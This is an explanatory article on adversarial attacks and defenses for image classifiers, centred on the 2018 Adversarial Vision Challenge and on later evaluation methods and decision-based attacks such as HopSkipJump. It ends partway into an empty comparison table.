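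DDN also differs from PGD in how it treats photographs that the network already mislabels. It shrinks the change whenever the current image is adversarial, and a mislabeled photograph counts as adversarial from the start. If the image stays mislabeled at every step, the change shrinks to less than 1 percent of its initial size within 100 iterations. The network then trains on a nearly clean photograph, while PGD would have made the photograph even harder to label. This should help accuracy on clean images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN labeled 89.0 percent of clean photographs correctly, compared with 87.3 percent for the model of Mądry and colleagues. The two networks had different designs and different limits on the training attack, so DDN may not be the only reason.

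For the contest, the team took a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Tiny ImageNet with DDN for nine epochs, or passes through the training set. *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Rony and Hafemann, 2018) provides the code and the trained model. The defense doesn't change the network's design or slow it down. The example command limits the change to each image to 1, while the results report gives a limit of 2.0, so running the command unmodified may not reproduce the contest entry.

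### The scores

Charts in the results report compare the three winners with two of the baselines, the ordinary ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 with adversarial logit pairing. Brendel and colleagues conclude from these charts that the winners did substantially better than the baselines in the contest's label-only setting. The report contains no table of final scores, and the track's AIcrowd page explains the scoring but lists no scores.

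*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the winners' own paper, reports that Petuum-CMU beat the second-placed entry by 11.41 percent in mean L2 distance. This is the only published margin, and it may differ from the official one because the official score was a median.

This matters because the two measures can disagree even about which model is better. Suppose two models have these distances on five photographs:

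| Model | Distances | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Q | 0.4, 1.2, 1.6, 1.8, 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

P has an 11 percent higher mean than Q but a lower median. Petuum-CMU ranked first officially, so it also had the highest median, but nobody has published the margin.

The lead was also small in absolute terms. If the second-placed model had a distance of about 1.6, the best untargeted attack's score, then a lead of 11.41 percent is a difference of 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than half of one 8-bit step per pixel value.

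Zhang and colleagues write that their model came first out of 1,995 submissions. Each participant submitted between five and six versions on average, so there were far fewer participants than submissions.

### Why clean accuracy mattered

None of the three winners relied on removing noise from the input, although several of the best defenses in the 2017 contest had. One likely reason is that attackers could now query the model and adapt, for example by using smoother noise that a filter doesn't remove.

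Two of the three winners combined several networks, and the third started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The scoring rule probably explains much of these choices, because it counted every mislabeled clean photograph as a distance of zero. Only the Wilson team says so directly, reporting that its ensemble mainly helped clean accuracy. For the other two this is an inference, since Petuum-CMU gives no reason for using three networks and JeromeR may have started from a pretrained network mainly to save time.

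A hypothetical example shows how strongly the scoring rewarded accuracy on clean photographs. Model A mislabels 20 percent of them, and its distances for the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Model B mislabels 35 percent, with the rest spread evenly between 0 and 5. B is 25 percent more robust on the photographs it labels correctly, but when mislabeled photographs count as zero, A's median over all photographs is 1.5 and B's is 1.15. A defender in B's position would gain more from correcting ordinary mistakes than from further robustness.

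Pretraining is a natural way to correct such mistakes. Pretraining on ImageNet gave JeromeR's network many more examples of the objects it had to recognize than the 500 per class in Tiny ImageNet. The test photographs were new, so they were unlikely to be in its training data.

Petuum-CMU's transfer tests on CIFAR-10 also suggest that clean accuracy counted for a lot. The team compared a TRADES network with its own version of the Mądry defense. The attacks came first from an ordinary surrogate, and then each defended network served as the surrogate against the other:

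| Defense | Clean accuracy | Under attack from an ordinary surrogate | Under attack from the other defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 88.6% | 87.6% | 70.1% |
| Mądry defense | 85.5% | 84.4% | 66.0% |

TRADES did better in both tests, but it was already 3.1 percentage points ahead without any attack. Its lead against the ordinary surrogate was 3.2 points, so almost all of that advantage came from clean accuracy. In the table's last column the lead was 4.1 points, but the two defenses faced different surrogates, so the comparison is less exact. Attacks using a robust surrogate lowered each defense's accuracy by 18 to 20 points, compared with about one point for an ordinary surrogate.

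The final ranking is weak evidence that TRADES is a better training method than the other two. Petuum-CMU's model included a ResNet-152, much deeper than any network in the other two entries, and JeromeR used only one network. No team published how its training method performed with another team's networks, or how much its score depended on ensembling or pretraining.

The contest is better evidence for adversarial training in general, since three teams independently finished in the top three with it. Adversarial training has remained the basis of the leading defenses. As of April 2026, the top entry in one ranking on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, used adversarial training with 50 million additional synthetic images. The second-place entry added a component to a network that had already been adversarially trained.

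## The same defenses under white-box attack

After the contest, the organizers ran four gradient-based attacks, with full access to the networks, against the three winning defenses and two of the baselines, the ordinary ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 with adversarial logit pairing. Brendel and colleagues compared the results with those of the five baseline attacks from the first round and the five winning untargeted attacks, all of which had access only to the networks' output labels.

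The winning defenses beat the baseline models in the label-only tests, but their lead carried over to the white-box test only "to a small extent". With 1,000 queries per photograph, the winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to the strength of the white-box attacks. These results, too, appear only as charts.

As the attacks improved during the contest, the scores became better estimates of robustness. The final scores were still too high, because the white-box attacks found adversarial images closer to the originals than the contest's attacks did.

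The defenses' small white-box gain is harder to explain. Some of their lead may have come from resisting the particular attacks submitted. For example, Wilson's training on images from the organizers' ResNet-18 baseline probably helps much less against someone who has Wilson's own gradients. The scoring rule may also have contributed by rewarding accuracy on clean photographs at the expense of robustness. Charts of five models can't separate these explanations, but researchers have run much more detailed white-box tests on other models built with the same methods.

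### Adversarial logit pairing

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write the training loss of this method as

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*) ) ]

where f gives the network's logits, D is a distance between two sets of logits, λ is the weight of the penalty, and δ* is the permitted change that most increases the loss on the true label. The first term rewards correct labels on clean photographs. The second penalizes the network when an attack changes its logits.

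Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 6 for "tiger cat" and 2 for "bus", and the training attack changes them to 4 and 3. Training penalizes the L2 distance between the two pairs, which is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. It can reduce this penalty as intended, by making the network less sensitive to small changes. It can also do so by making the training attack fail, for example by creating small bumps in the loss around the photograph, where a short gradient search gets stuck. The penalty then drops to almost zero even if the network still classifies a nearby image as "bus".

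Engstrom and colleagues found such bumps around some test images in an ImageNet model that the method's inventors had released. The inventors had claimed 27.9 percent accuracy under targeted attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 98.6 percent of cases. The inventors acknowledged the result but replied that their published figure came from different models, which they had not released.

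Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested another released model, this one for Tiny ImageNet, the contest's dataset. It was a ResNet-50 that the inventors had pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with logit pairing. The contest's baseline sounds very similar, and Alexey Kurakin was both a co-inventor of the method and a contest organizer, but the two may have been different models. Mosbach and colleagues compared the released model with networks that they trained from scratch. They used targeted PGD attacks, again with a limit of 16 out of 255:

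| Model | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing (released model) | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only adversarial images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
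| Only adversarial images, logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looks like the most robust of the six under the weakest attack, which takes 10 steps, but falls behind all four adversarially trained networks under the strongest. The weakest attack computes 10 gradients per photograph and the strongest up to 40,000. A researcher who ran only the 10-step attack would have ranked these models wrongly despite having full access to them.

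When half the training images were adversarial, logit pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4 to 13.5 percent. When all of them were adversarial, it raised that accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether these gains are real or also result from a distorted loss. They also point out that the ImageNet model with 0.6 percent accuracy was trained on clean examples, while the method's inventors mainly recommended a mixture of clean and adversarial ones. The 0.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the recommended version works.

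The restarts matter because of the bumps in the loss surface. On a robust network, PGD tends to reach about the same loss from any starting point, as Mądry and colleagues had found with 100,000 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues ran 10,000 restarts on single MNIST digits against a network trained with clean logit pairing, a variant of the method that requires less computation. For some digits, only a few starting points led to an adversarial image.

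### TRADES with a weak attack and a strong one

TRADES, the method behind the winning defense, held up much better. In Petuum-CMU's transfer tests on CIFAR-10, a network with a penalty weight (1/λ) of 1 lost one percentage point of accuracy to attacks from an ordinary surrogate and 18.5 points to attacks from an adversarially trained one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* also reports that a white-box attack using 20 steps of PGD, with the same limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) on the change to each pixel value, lowered this network's accuracy by 39.5 points. Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate therefore caused a little less than half as many additional errors as the white-box attack, and attacks from the ordinary surrogate caused almost none.

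The team ran several white-box attacks on this network and on a second one with a weight of 6:

| Attack | Weight 1 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| Carlini & Wagner | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| DeepFool | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.9% | 56.4% |

Under PGD, the network with the larger weight is more robust by 7.5 points. The Carlini & Wagner attack gives the opposite order, although it also uses the network's gradients. It probably did badly because it minimizes the L2 distance, so it can concentrate its changes in a few pixel values and exceed the limit there. Its results mostly reflect clean accuracy. An attack from an ordinary surrogate would probably have misled the team in the same way. It left the network with the smaller weight at 87.6 percent accuracy, while the other network labels only 84.9 percent of photographs correctly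 without any attack.

Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered each network's accuracy by only about 0.2 points. This is a good sign, because the released logit-pairing model lost more than two thirds of its apparent robustness when Mosbach and colleagues increased the number and size of the steps.

The weight also mattered more than the choice between TRADES and the older method of Mądry and colleagues, whose network was 47.0 percent accurate under 20 steps of PGD. TRADES was 2.1 points ahead with a weight of 1 and 9.6 points ahead with a weight of 6. Petuum-CMU did not publish the weight it used in the contest, so we can't tell from these results how robust the winning entry was.

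### AutoAttack

PGD results depend on the number of steps, the step size and the loss, and the inventor of a defense usually chooses all three. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove these choices. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a photograph as lost if any of them succeeds:

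- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine different wrong classes
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the closest adversarial image, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, a random search that sees the model's scores but no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the permitted change and checks its progress at fixed points. With 100 steps, the first two checkpoints come after steps 22 and 41. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. This lets the attack explore the whole neighborhood with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

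The new loss avoids the problem seen with defensive distillation, where large logits made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanish. It is called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose a photograph of a tiger cat has logits of 8 for "tiger cat", 5 for "bus" and 2 for "teapot". The loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. With logits of 800, 500 and 200 it is still −0.5, so a defender can't change the loss by multiplying all the logits by 100. The loss turns positive when the predicted label becomes wrong. AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula so that the attack can target a chosen class.

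Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The figures for the methods from the contest fell only slightly. The TRADES network with a weight of 6 went from 56.4 to 53.1 percent, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.0 to 44.0 percent, so TRADES kept nearly the same lead over the older method.

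The four CIFAR-10 networks that did better than TRADES under a nearly identical limit kept between 53.4 and 59.5 percent accuracy. The top two used additional training data. Croce and Hein conclude that the most robust defenses all used variations of adversarial training or were fine-tuned with it.

AutoAttack then became the standard test on RobustBench. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a leaderboard of more than 120 defenses that lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy. The second figure is needed because another attack sometimes lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimum test for new defenses.

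#### DDN training

JeromeR's training method also did well in white-box tests, though its comparison with the older defense by Mądry and colleagues was somewhat unfair. Rony and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 network with DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack and kept the closest adversarial image any of them found. The median L2 distance between the original and adversarial images was 0.12 for an ordinary network, 0.58 for the Mądry network and 0.82 for the DDN-trained one. When changes were limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, the Mądry network kept 56.1 percent accuracy and the DDN-trained one 67.6 percent. On MNIST, with a limit of 1.5, their accuracies were 67.3 and 87.2 percent.

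The Mądry network was trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel value, while the DDN-trained network was trained against attacks measured by L2 distance, as in the test. The AutoAttack results allow a fairer comparison because they include five CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness. The DDN-trained network kept 66.4 percent accuracy under attack, only 1.2 points below its original figure, but three of the other four did better, with 67.7 to 72.9 percent. The method is sound, but much of its lead over the Mądry network probably came from training with the distance used in the test.

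### Whether the ranking changes

If defenses ranked in the same order under every kind of attack, a label-only contest would pick the right winner even if its measured distances were too large. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on eight CIFAR-10 models, using white-box, transfer, score-based and label-only attacks.

The main white-box attack in the table below is the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. For the transfer column, Dong and colleagues ran BIM on the TRADES network as a surrogate, and on the Mądry network when the target was TRADES itself. NES and NATTACK see scores and had up to 20,000 queries per image. NES estimates a gradient from random nearby images, and NATTACK learns a random distribution of changes that are likely to fool the model. All attacks could change each value by 8 out of 255:

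| Defense | Clean | White-box BIM | Transfer BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Mądry defense | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 34.3% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
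| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Convex is a training method with a mathematical guarantee for small changes. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. ADP trains several networks to make varied predictions, and DeepDefense adds a training penalty that favors large minimum distances.

The models rank in the same order under NES as under the white-box attack, except that RSE rises from fourth place to first. RSE's outputs vary at random, so an attack that compares the scores of slightly different images mostly measures noise. NATTACK is less affected by this noise, but RSE's accuracy under it is still about twice its white-box accuracy.

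This table strongly supports the contest's rule against random models. Without that rule, a random model could have come first in a query-based test even though anyone with its gradients could easily fool it. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark that reports black-box and white-box robustness side by side, also requires a deterministic network for its black-box test.

Transfer attacks change the ranking much more. The undefended network ranks third, just ahead of the Mądry defense, though the white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Convex drops from third place to last. Clean accuracy explains most of these changes. The undefended network started at 92.6 percent and lost 22 points, while Convex started at 66.3 percent and lost 10.

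The choice of surrogate probably also matters. Dong and colleagues used robust surrogates because images from the other models rarely fooled TRADES or the Mądry defense. An ordinary surrogate would probably have fooled the undefended network much more often, since the two would share more weaknesses. Each transfer result applies to a particular pair of models, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) noted that transfer attacks still had no standardized benchmark, and proposed one.

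Dong and colleagues tested two label-only attacks with L2 distance: the Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack, a later version of csy530216's contest entry. They report the results as curves. The defenses behaved much as they had against score-based attacks, and RSE again resisted the attacks. On ImageNet, two defenses that randomly transform the image or add noise had the highest accuracy in most score-based and label-only tests. An adversarially trained model was the most robust in the white-box tests on ImageNet.

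These results give some support to the contest's ranking, because attacks with enough queries put the deterministic defenses in nearly the right order. But the contest's best attacks combined queries with transfer and received only 1,000 labels, while NES received up to 20,000 sets of scores, so clean accuracy probably influenced the contest's order more than the order in the NES column.

#### A puzzle about the size of the gains

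In the same study, TRADES had a much larger lead over the undefended network under white-box attack than under the transfer attack. Under the transfer attack, the median L∞ distance was 0.049 for the undefended network and 0.069 for TRADES, a factor of 1.4. Under white-box attack, the distances were 0.002 and 0.037, a factor of about 18. Most of the benefit of adversarial training was therefore not visible under the weaker transfer attack. The organizers' charts show the opposite pattern in the contest, where the winning defenses had a clear lead under label-only attacks and a small one under white-box attack.

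The difference may lie in the dataset. Under the strongest attack by Mosbach and colleagues, adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet raised accuracy from 0.4 percent to at most 16.5 percent, with a larger perturbation limit than in the CIFAR-10 tests. Contestants may also have chosen milder training than researchers did on CIFAR-10, because they had 200 classes to distinguish and were penalized for every mislabeled clean photograph. The contest attacks also combined surrogates with queries, which made them more effective against an undefended model than transfer alone. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes.

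### When an attack with less access does better

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, attacks with full access to the model sometimes did worse than attacks with less access, though full access should never be a disadvantage. NATTACK, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced ADP's accuracy to 2.4 percent, while white-box BIM reduced it only to 12.2 percent. BIM must have missed some adversarial images.

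Croce and Hein found a more extreme case in a defense that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. The network labels 79.3 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their paper reported 52.4 percent accuracy under attack. FAB, which depends on gradients, found no adversarial images. The better of the two Auto-PGD versions lowered accuracy to 32.3 percent. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.4 percent, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.5 percent.

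Even good defenses have a milder form of this problem. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of nine networks and tied for first on the ninth. One of the nine, a TRADES network, kept 95.6 percent accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD but 93.0 percent under Square Attack.

Such a comparison can reveal masked gradients without showing how weak the defense is. Mosbach and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. Its accuracy was 70.6 percent under PGD with default settings and 54.1 percent under SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores. The gap suggested masked gradients, but even the lower figure greatly overstated the network's robustness. PGD with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0 percent.

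NATTACK, Square Attack and SPSA all rely on scores, which a defender can also distort, so the label-only check that Carlini and colleagues recommend is still useful. The contest's limit of 1,000 queries would usually be too low for this check, because even the winning attacks did not quite match the white-box ones.

A failed black-box attack is even weaker evidence of robustness when the defense is randomized, and a competent white-box attack is much more informative. Croce and Hein tested an ensemble of networks with random noise and found that Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 78.6 percent, about four points below its clean accuracy. They then averaged 20 gradient computations at every step of Auto-PGD to cancel much of the noise, and the full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 45.6 percent.

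### Median distance and accuracy at a fixed size

Some of the differences between the contest and the white-box tests come from how they summarize results. Both summaries can be read from a curve of a model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A test with a fixed limit gives the accuracy at one size. The contest's score is a median that counts mislabeled clean photographs as zero, so it gives the size at which accuracy falls to 50 percent.

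The DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 67.6 percent at an L2 distance of 0.5 and 39.9 percent at 1.0, and its median distance of 0.82 lies between the two. The Mądry network has accuracies of 56.1 and 24.4 percent at the same distances and a median of 0.58. The DDN-trained network is therefore the more robust of the two by both accuracy and median distance.

They can disagree when two curves cross. In the white-box tests by Dong and colleagues, TRADES was more accurate than the Mądry defense when each value could change by up to 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. A single number can't show this crossover, so Dong and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, also uses these curves and uses AutoAttack for the white-box tests.

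On Tiny ImageNet, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of defenses. Mosbach and colleagues' four adversarially trained networks labeled between 37 and 46 percent of clean images correctly. If they did about as well on the contest's photographs, more than half of each network's distances would be zero, and so would its contest score. The released logit-pairing model, with 72 percent clean accuracy, would have scored above zero as long as the distances on the photographs it got right were large enough. But it was far easier to fool than the other four in the strongest white-box test.

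That test also allowed much larger changes than those that decided the contest. A change of 16 out of 255 in every value of a Tiny ImageNet photograph is an L2 distance of about 7.0, more than four times the best untargeted attack's score of 1.6. The attacks were also targeted, which makes them harder to carry out. A network can do well at a distance of 1.6 and fail completely at 7.0, so the white-box figures for logit pairing don't show what the contest's baseline would have scored against a perfect attack.

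## Decision-based attacks since 2018

When a random step changes the label back to "tiger cat", the Boundary Attack discards the step and draws another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, considered this wasteful, because if a small step in one direction leads out of the "bus" region, a step in the opposite direction probably leads deeper into it. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses the labels of both failed and successful steps to estimate which way the decision boundary faces.

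### How HopSkipJump works

The attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and repeats three steps:

1. Search the straight line from this image to the photograph, halving the interval each time, for a point just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
2. Query B random images very close to this point, and use their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary that leads into the adversarial region.
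3. Move the image in the estimated direction. If it is no longer adversarial, halve the step until it is.

Step 3 usually moves the image farther from the photograph but deeper into the adversarial region. The next search along the line to the photograph then tends to find a boundary point closer to it than the previous one.

For the estimate, let x be the point on the boundary, u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1, and δ a small distance. The function φ is +1 if the model gives an image an adversarial label and −1 if it doesn't:

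n̂ = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

A direction that leads to "bus" enters the average as it is, and one that leads to "tiger cat" enters it reversed.

The two-value images from the Boundary Attack example can illustrate one round. The photograph is at (0, 0), and the model labels a point "bus" if its first coordinate is at least 1, so the minimum distance is 1. Suppose the first search stops at (1, 1), at distance 1.41, and the three random directions are (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, −0.96). Steps in the first and third directions lead to "bus", and a step in the second leads to "tiger cat". Reversing the second direction and adding all three gives (1.68, −0.76), which is 24 degrees off the true normal, (1, 0). A step of length 1.41 in this direction leads to (2.29, 0.42). The line from there to the photograph crosses the boundary at (1, 0.18), which reduces the distance from 1.41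 to 1.02.

Rounds take more queries in practice. With the published settings, each search takes 21 halvings for an image of the contest's size. The first round uses 100 random images and round t uses 100·√t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. The Boundary Attack can take about 500 steps with the same number of queries.

The search never stops exactly on the boundary, so one label usually turns up more often than the other among the random images. HopSkipJump therefore subtracts the average label before adding up the directions. If 70 of 100 images come back as "bus", the average is 0.4, so each "bus" direction is weighted by 0.6 and each "tiger cat" direction by −1.4. Chen and colleagues prove that this makes the estimate less noisy when the imbalance exceeds roughly 1/√B.

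### What the theorems prove

Let S(x) be the model's score for the adversarial label minus its score for the true one, so that S is zero on the boundary. Chen and colleagues assume that the gradient of S changes smoothly near x, at a rate of at most L, and prove that

cos(E[n̂], ∇S(x)) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²)

Here d is the number of pixel values and E[n̂] is the estimate averaged over all possible random directions. As δ approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches 1, so on average the estimate points in the correct direction. On a curved boundary the error can grow with (δd)², so the attack uses a δ proportional to 1/d.

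Another theorem, about the attack as a whole, assumes two classes, a gradient that never gets close to zero on the boundary, and an attacker who knows this gradient exactly. If the step length in round t is the current distance times t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, the attack converges to a point where the line from the photograph meets the boundary at a right angle. The closest adversarial example has this property, but so do points that are closer than their neighbors without being the closest overall. The program uses q = 1/2, just outside the range of the proof, and has only estimated gradients. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try this design, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, q = 1/2 did better than the other step-size rules that Chen and colleagues tried.

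### Why smooth noise saves queries

Neither theorem covers the quality of a single estimate from 100 labels, which is what matters to an attacker with 1,000 queries. This quality is easy to calculate if the boundary is flat near x.

Each random direction has a small component along the true normal, on average about √(2/(πd)) in size. The labels turn all these components the same way, so they add up to B·√(2/(πd)). The remaining components point in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length about √B. If B is much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

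√( 2B / (πd) )

With d = 12,288 and B = 100, the cosine is about 0.07, or about 86 degrees off, where a perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. The estimate is still useful because its cosine is about eight times the 0.009 typical of a single random direction.

An attacker can improve the estimate by drawing the random directions from a smaller space. The contest entry by csy530216 used noise made from 300 numbers. For such a small space the short formula is slightly too optimistic, because B is no longer much smaller than d. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give a more exact one, which for a flat boundary and error-free labels becomes

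cos ≈ 1 / √( 1 + π(d − 1)/(2B) )

With d = 300 and B = 100, the cosine is 0.42. Reaching this value in the full space would take about 4,100 labels per estimate, four times the contest's limit for the whole attack.

The 0.42, however, measures agreement only with the part of the normal that lies within the 300-dimensional space. If that part has half the normal's length, the overall cosine is 0.21. A space chosen at random would contain only about 16 percent of the normal's length, which gives an overall cosine just under 0.07. The attacker gains only if the space contains more than about 17 percent.

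Smooth noise therefore helps only if the boundary's normal is unusually smooth, as the measurements suggest it often is. In tests by Guo and colleagues, low-frequency noise cut most of the Boundary Attack's queries, and Perlin noise greatly improved ttbrunner's random guesses. These two attacks and csy530216's random walk don't estimate a normal, but the same arithmetic applies to their random steps. In a 300-dimensional space, a random step has a typical cosine of 0.058 with the part of the normal inside that space, more than six times the value for the full image.

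### How many queries HopSkipJump saved

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, the search over directions that Cheng, Le and colleagues had published in 2018. On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries. After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack reached 2.71 and OPT reached 5.26, so HopSkipJump did better than both with a quarter of the queries.

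Targeted attacks on ImageNet still took many queries. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 72, compared with 87 for the Boundary Attack, and at either distance the adversarial image would still have looked mostly like the starting picture. HopSkipJump's median fell to 11 after 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, which has small images and only ten classes, targeted HopSkipJump took 5,000 to 10,000 queries to reach about the same distance as the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack.

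The saving in queries depends on how well the older attack runs. Cheng, Le and colleagues had earlier tested the Boundary Attack, also on ImageNet and a ResNet-50. Its distance was still more than twice the 2.71 that Chen and colleagues measured, even after about six times as many queries. The earlier figure is an average, not a median, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The starting image and the program's settings also matter a lot.

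### Searching over directions

OPT looks for the direction θ with the smallest distance g(θ) to the boundary, and it runs a new binary search for every slight change of direction it tries. Sign-OPT, which Cheng and others published in 2019, replaces this search with a single query that checks the label at the old distance along the new direction. If the label is "bus", the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if it is still "tiger cat", the boundary is farther away. Sign-OPT averages many of these results to estimate the gradient of g, much as HopSkipJump averages labels to estimate the normal to the boundary.

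RayS, a 2020 attack by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu, minimizes the L∞ distance without estimating gradients. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all values moving up, then tries reversing the direction for half of the image at a time, then a quarter, and so on, keeping each reversal that brings the decision boundary closer.

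For each promising direction, RayS runs a halving search, which takes about ten queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without finding either distance. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.20, and the unknown distances for two new directions are 0.09 and 0.13. At 0.20 both directions give "bus", so the test is inconclusive. At 0.10 the first gives "bus" and the second gives "tiger cat". The attacker therefore keeps the first direction after four queries, and 0.10 becomes the new best distance.

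If a fraction *a* of all directions reach the decision boundary within the tested distance, the test separates two independent directions with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is highest, at one half, when *a* is one half. A variant called ADBA-md therefore tests at the estimated median instead of the midpoint of the interval. In theory, it needs an average of two tests per comparison, or four queries, since each test takes two. In practice, it took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet networks.

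Attacks of this kind would have been poorly suited to the contest, which measured L2 distance. Moving every value by the same amount minimizes the L∞ distance for a given L2 distance. In an image of the contest's size, moving every value by 0.05, the limit Wang and colleagues allowed, gives an L2 distance of 5.5, more than three times the winning score.

### Subspaces, geometry and customized sampling

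In 2020 Huichen Li and colleagues published QEBA, which applies the dimension argument to HopSkipJump. It keeps HopSkipJump's three steps but draws the random directions from a smaller space. The space can consist of low-resolution noise enlarged to full size, low-frequency patterns, or the directions that most affect the outputs of a set of surrogate models. Two later attacks also build on HopSkipJump. NonLinear-BA generates the random directions with a neural network, and PSBA searches for the best size of the space.

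GeoDA, published by Rahmati and colleagues in 2020, uses the shape of the decision boundary, which it treats as nearly flat. It estimates the boundary's normal the way HopSkipJump does, then searches along that normal from the original image, because the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it.

SurFree, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer in 2021, picks a random plane containing the photograph and the current adversarial image instead of estimating a normal. It then moves the adversarial image along a circle in that plane, whose diameter is the line between the two images. If the boundary is flat, its closest point to the photograph within the plane lies on this circle. In the two-value example, the photograph is at (0, 0) and the current image at (1, 1), and the circle passes through (1, 0), the closest adversarial example. Every move along the circle toward the photograph shortens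 the distance, so the attack can continue until the label changes. CGBA, by Reza and colleagues in 2023, uses an estimate of the normal to choose the plane, then searches along a half circle, which also works if the boundary is curved.

In 2020, Yucheng Shi, Yahong Han and Qi Tian published CAB, which returned to the Boundary Attack's random walk. It changes each pixel value by a random amount that depends on how much that value has already changed, and it shifts new proposals away from those that have failed. Its successor, CISA, starts from a transfer attack and also adjusts its step sizes as it runs.

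### Comparing the attacks

The table collects results for untargeted attacks from several tests. Only rows with the same letter are comparable. A and B come from Chen and colleagues, C comes from Wang and colleagues, and D is the winning score in the contest's untargeted track.

| Test | Attack | Dataset and model | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
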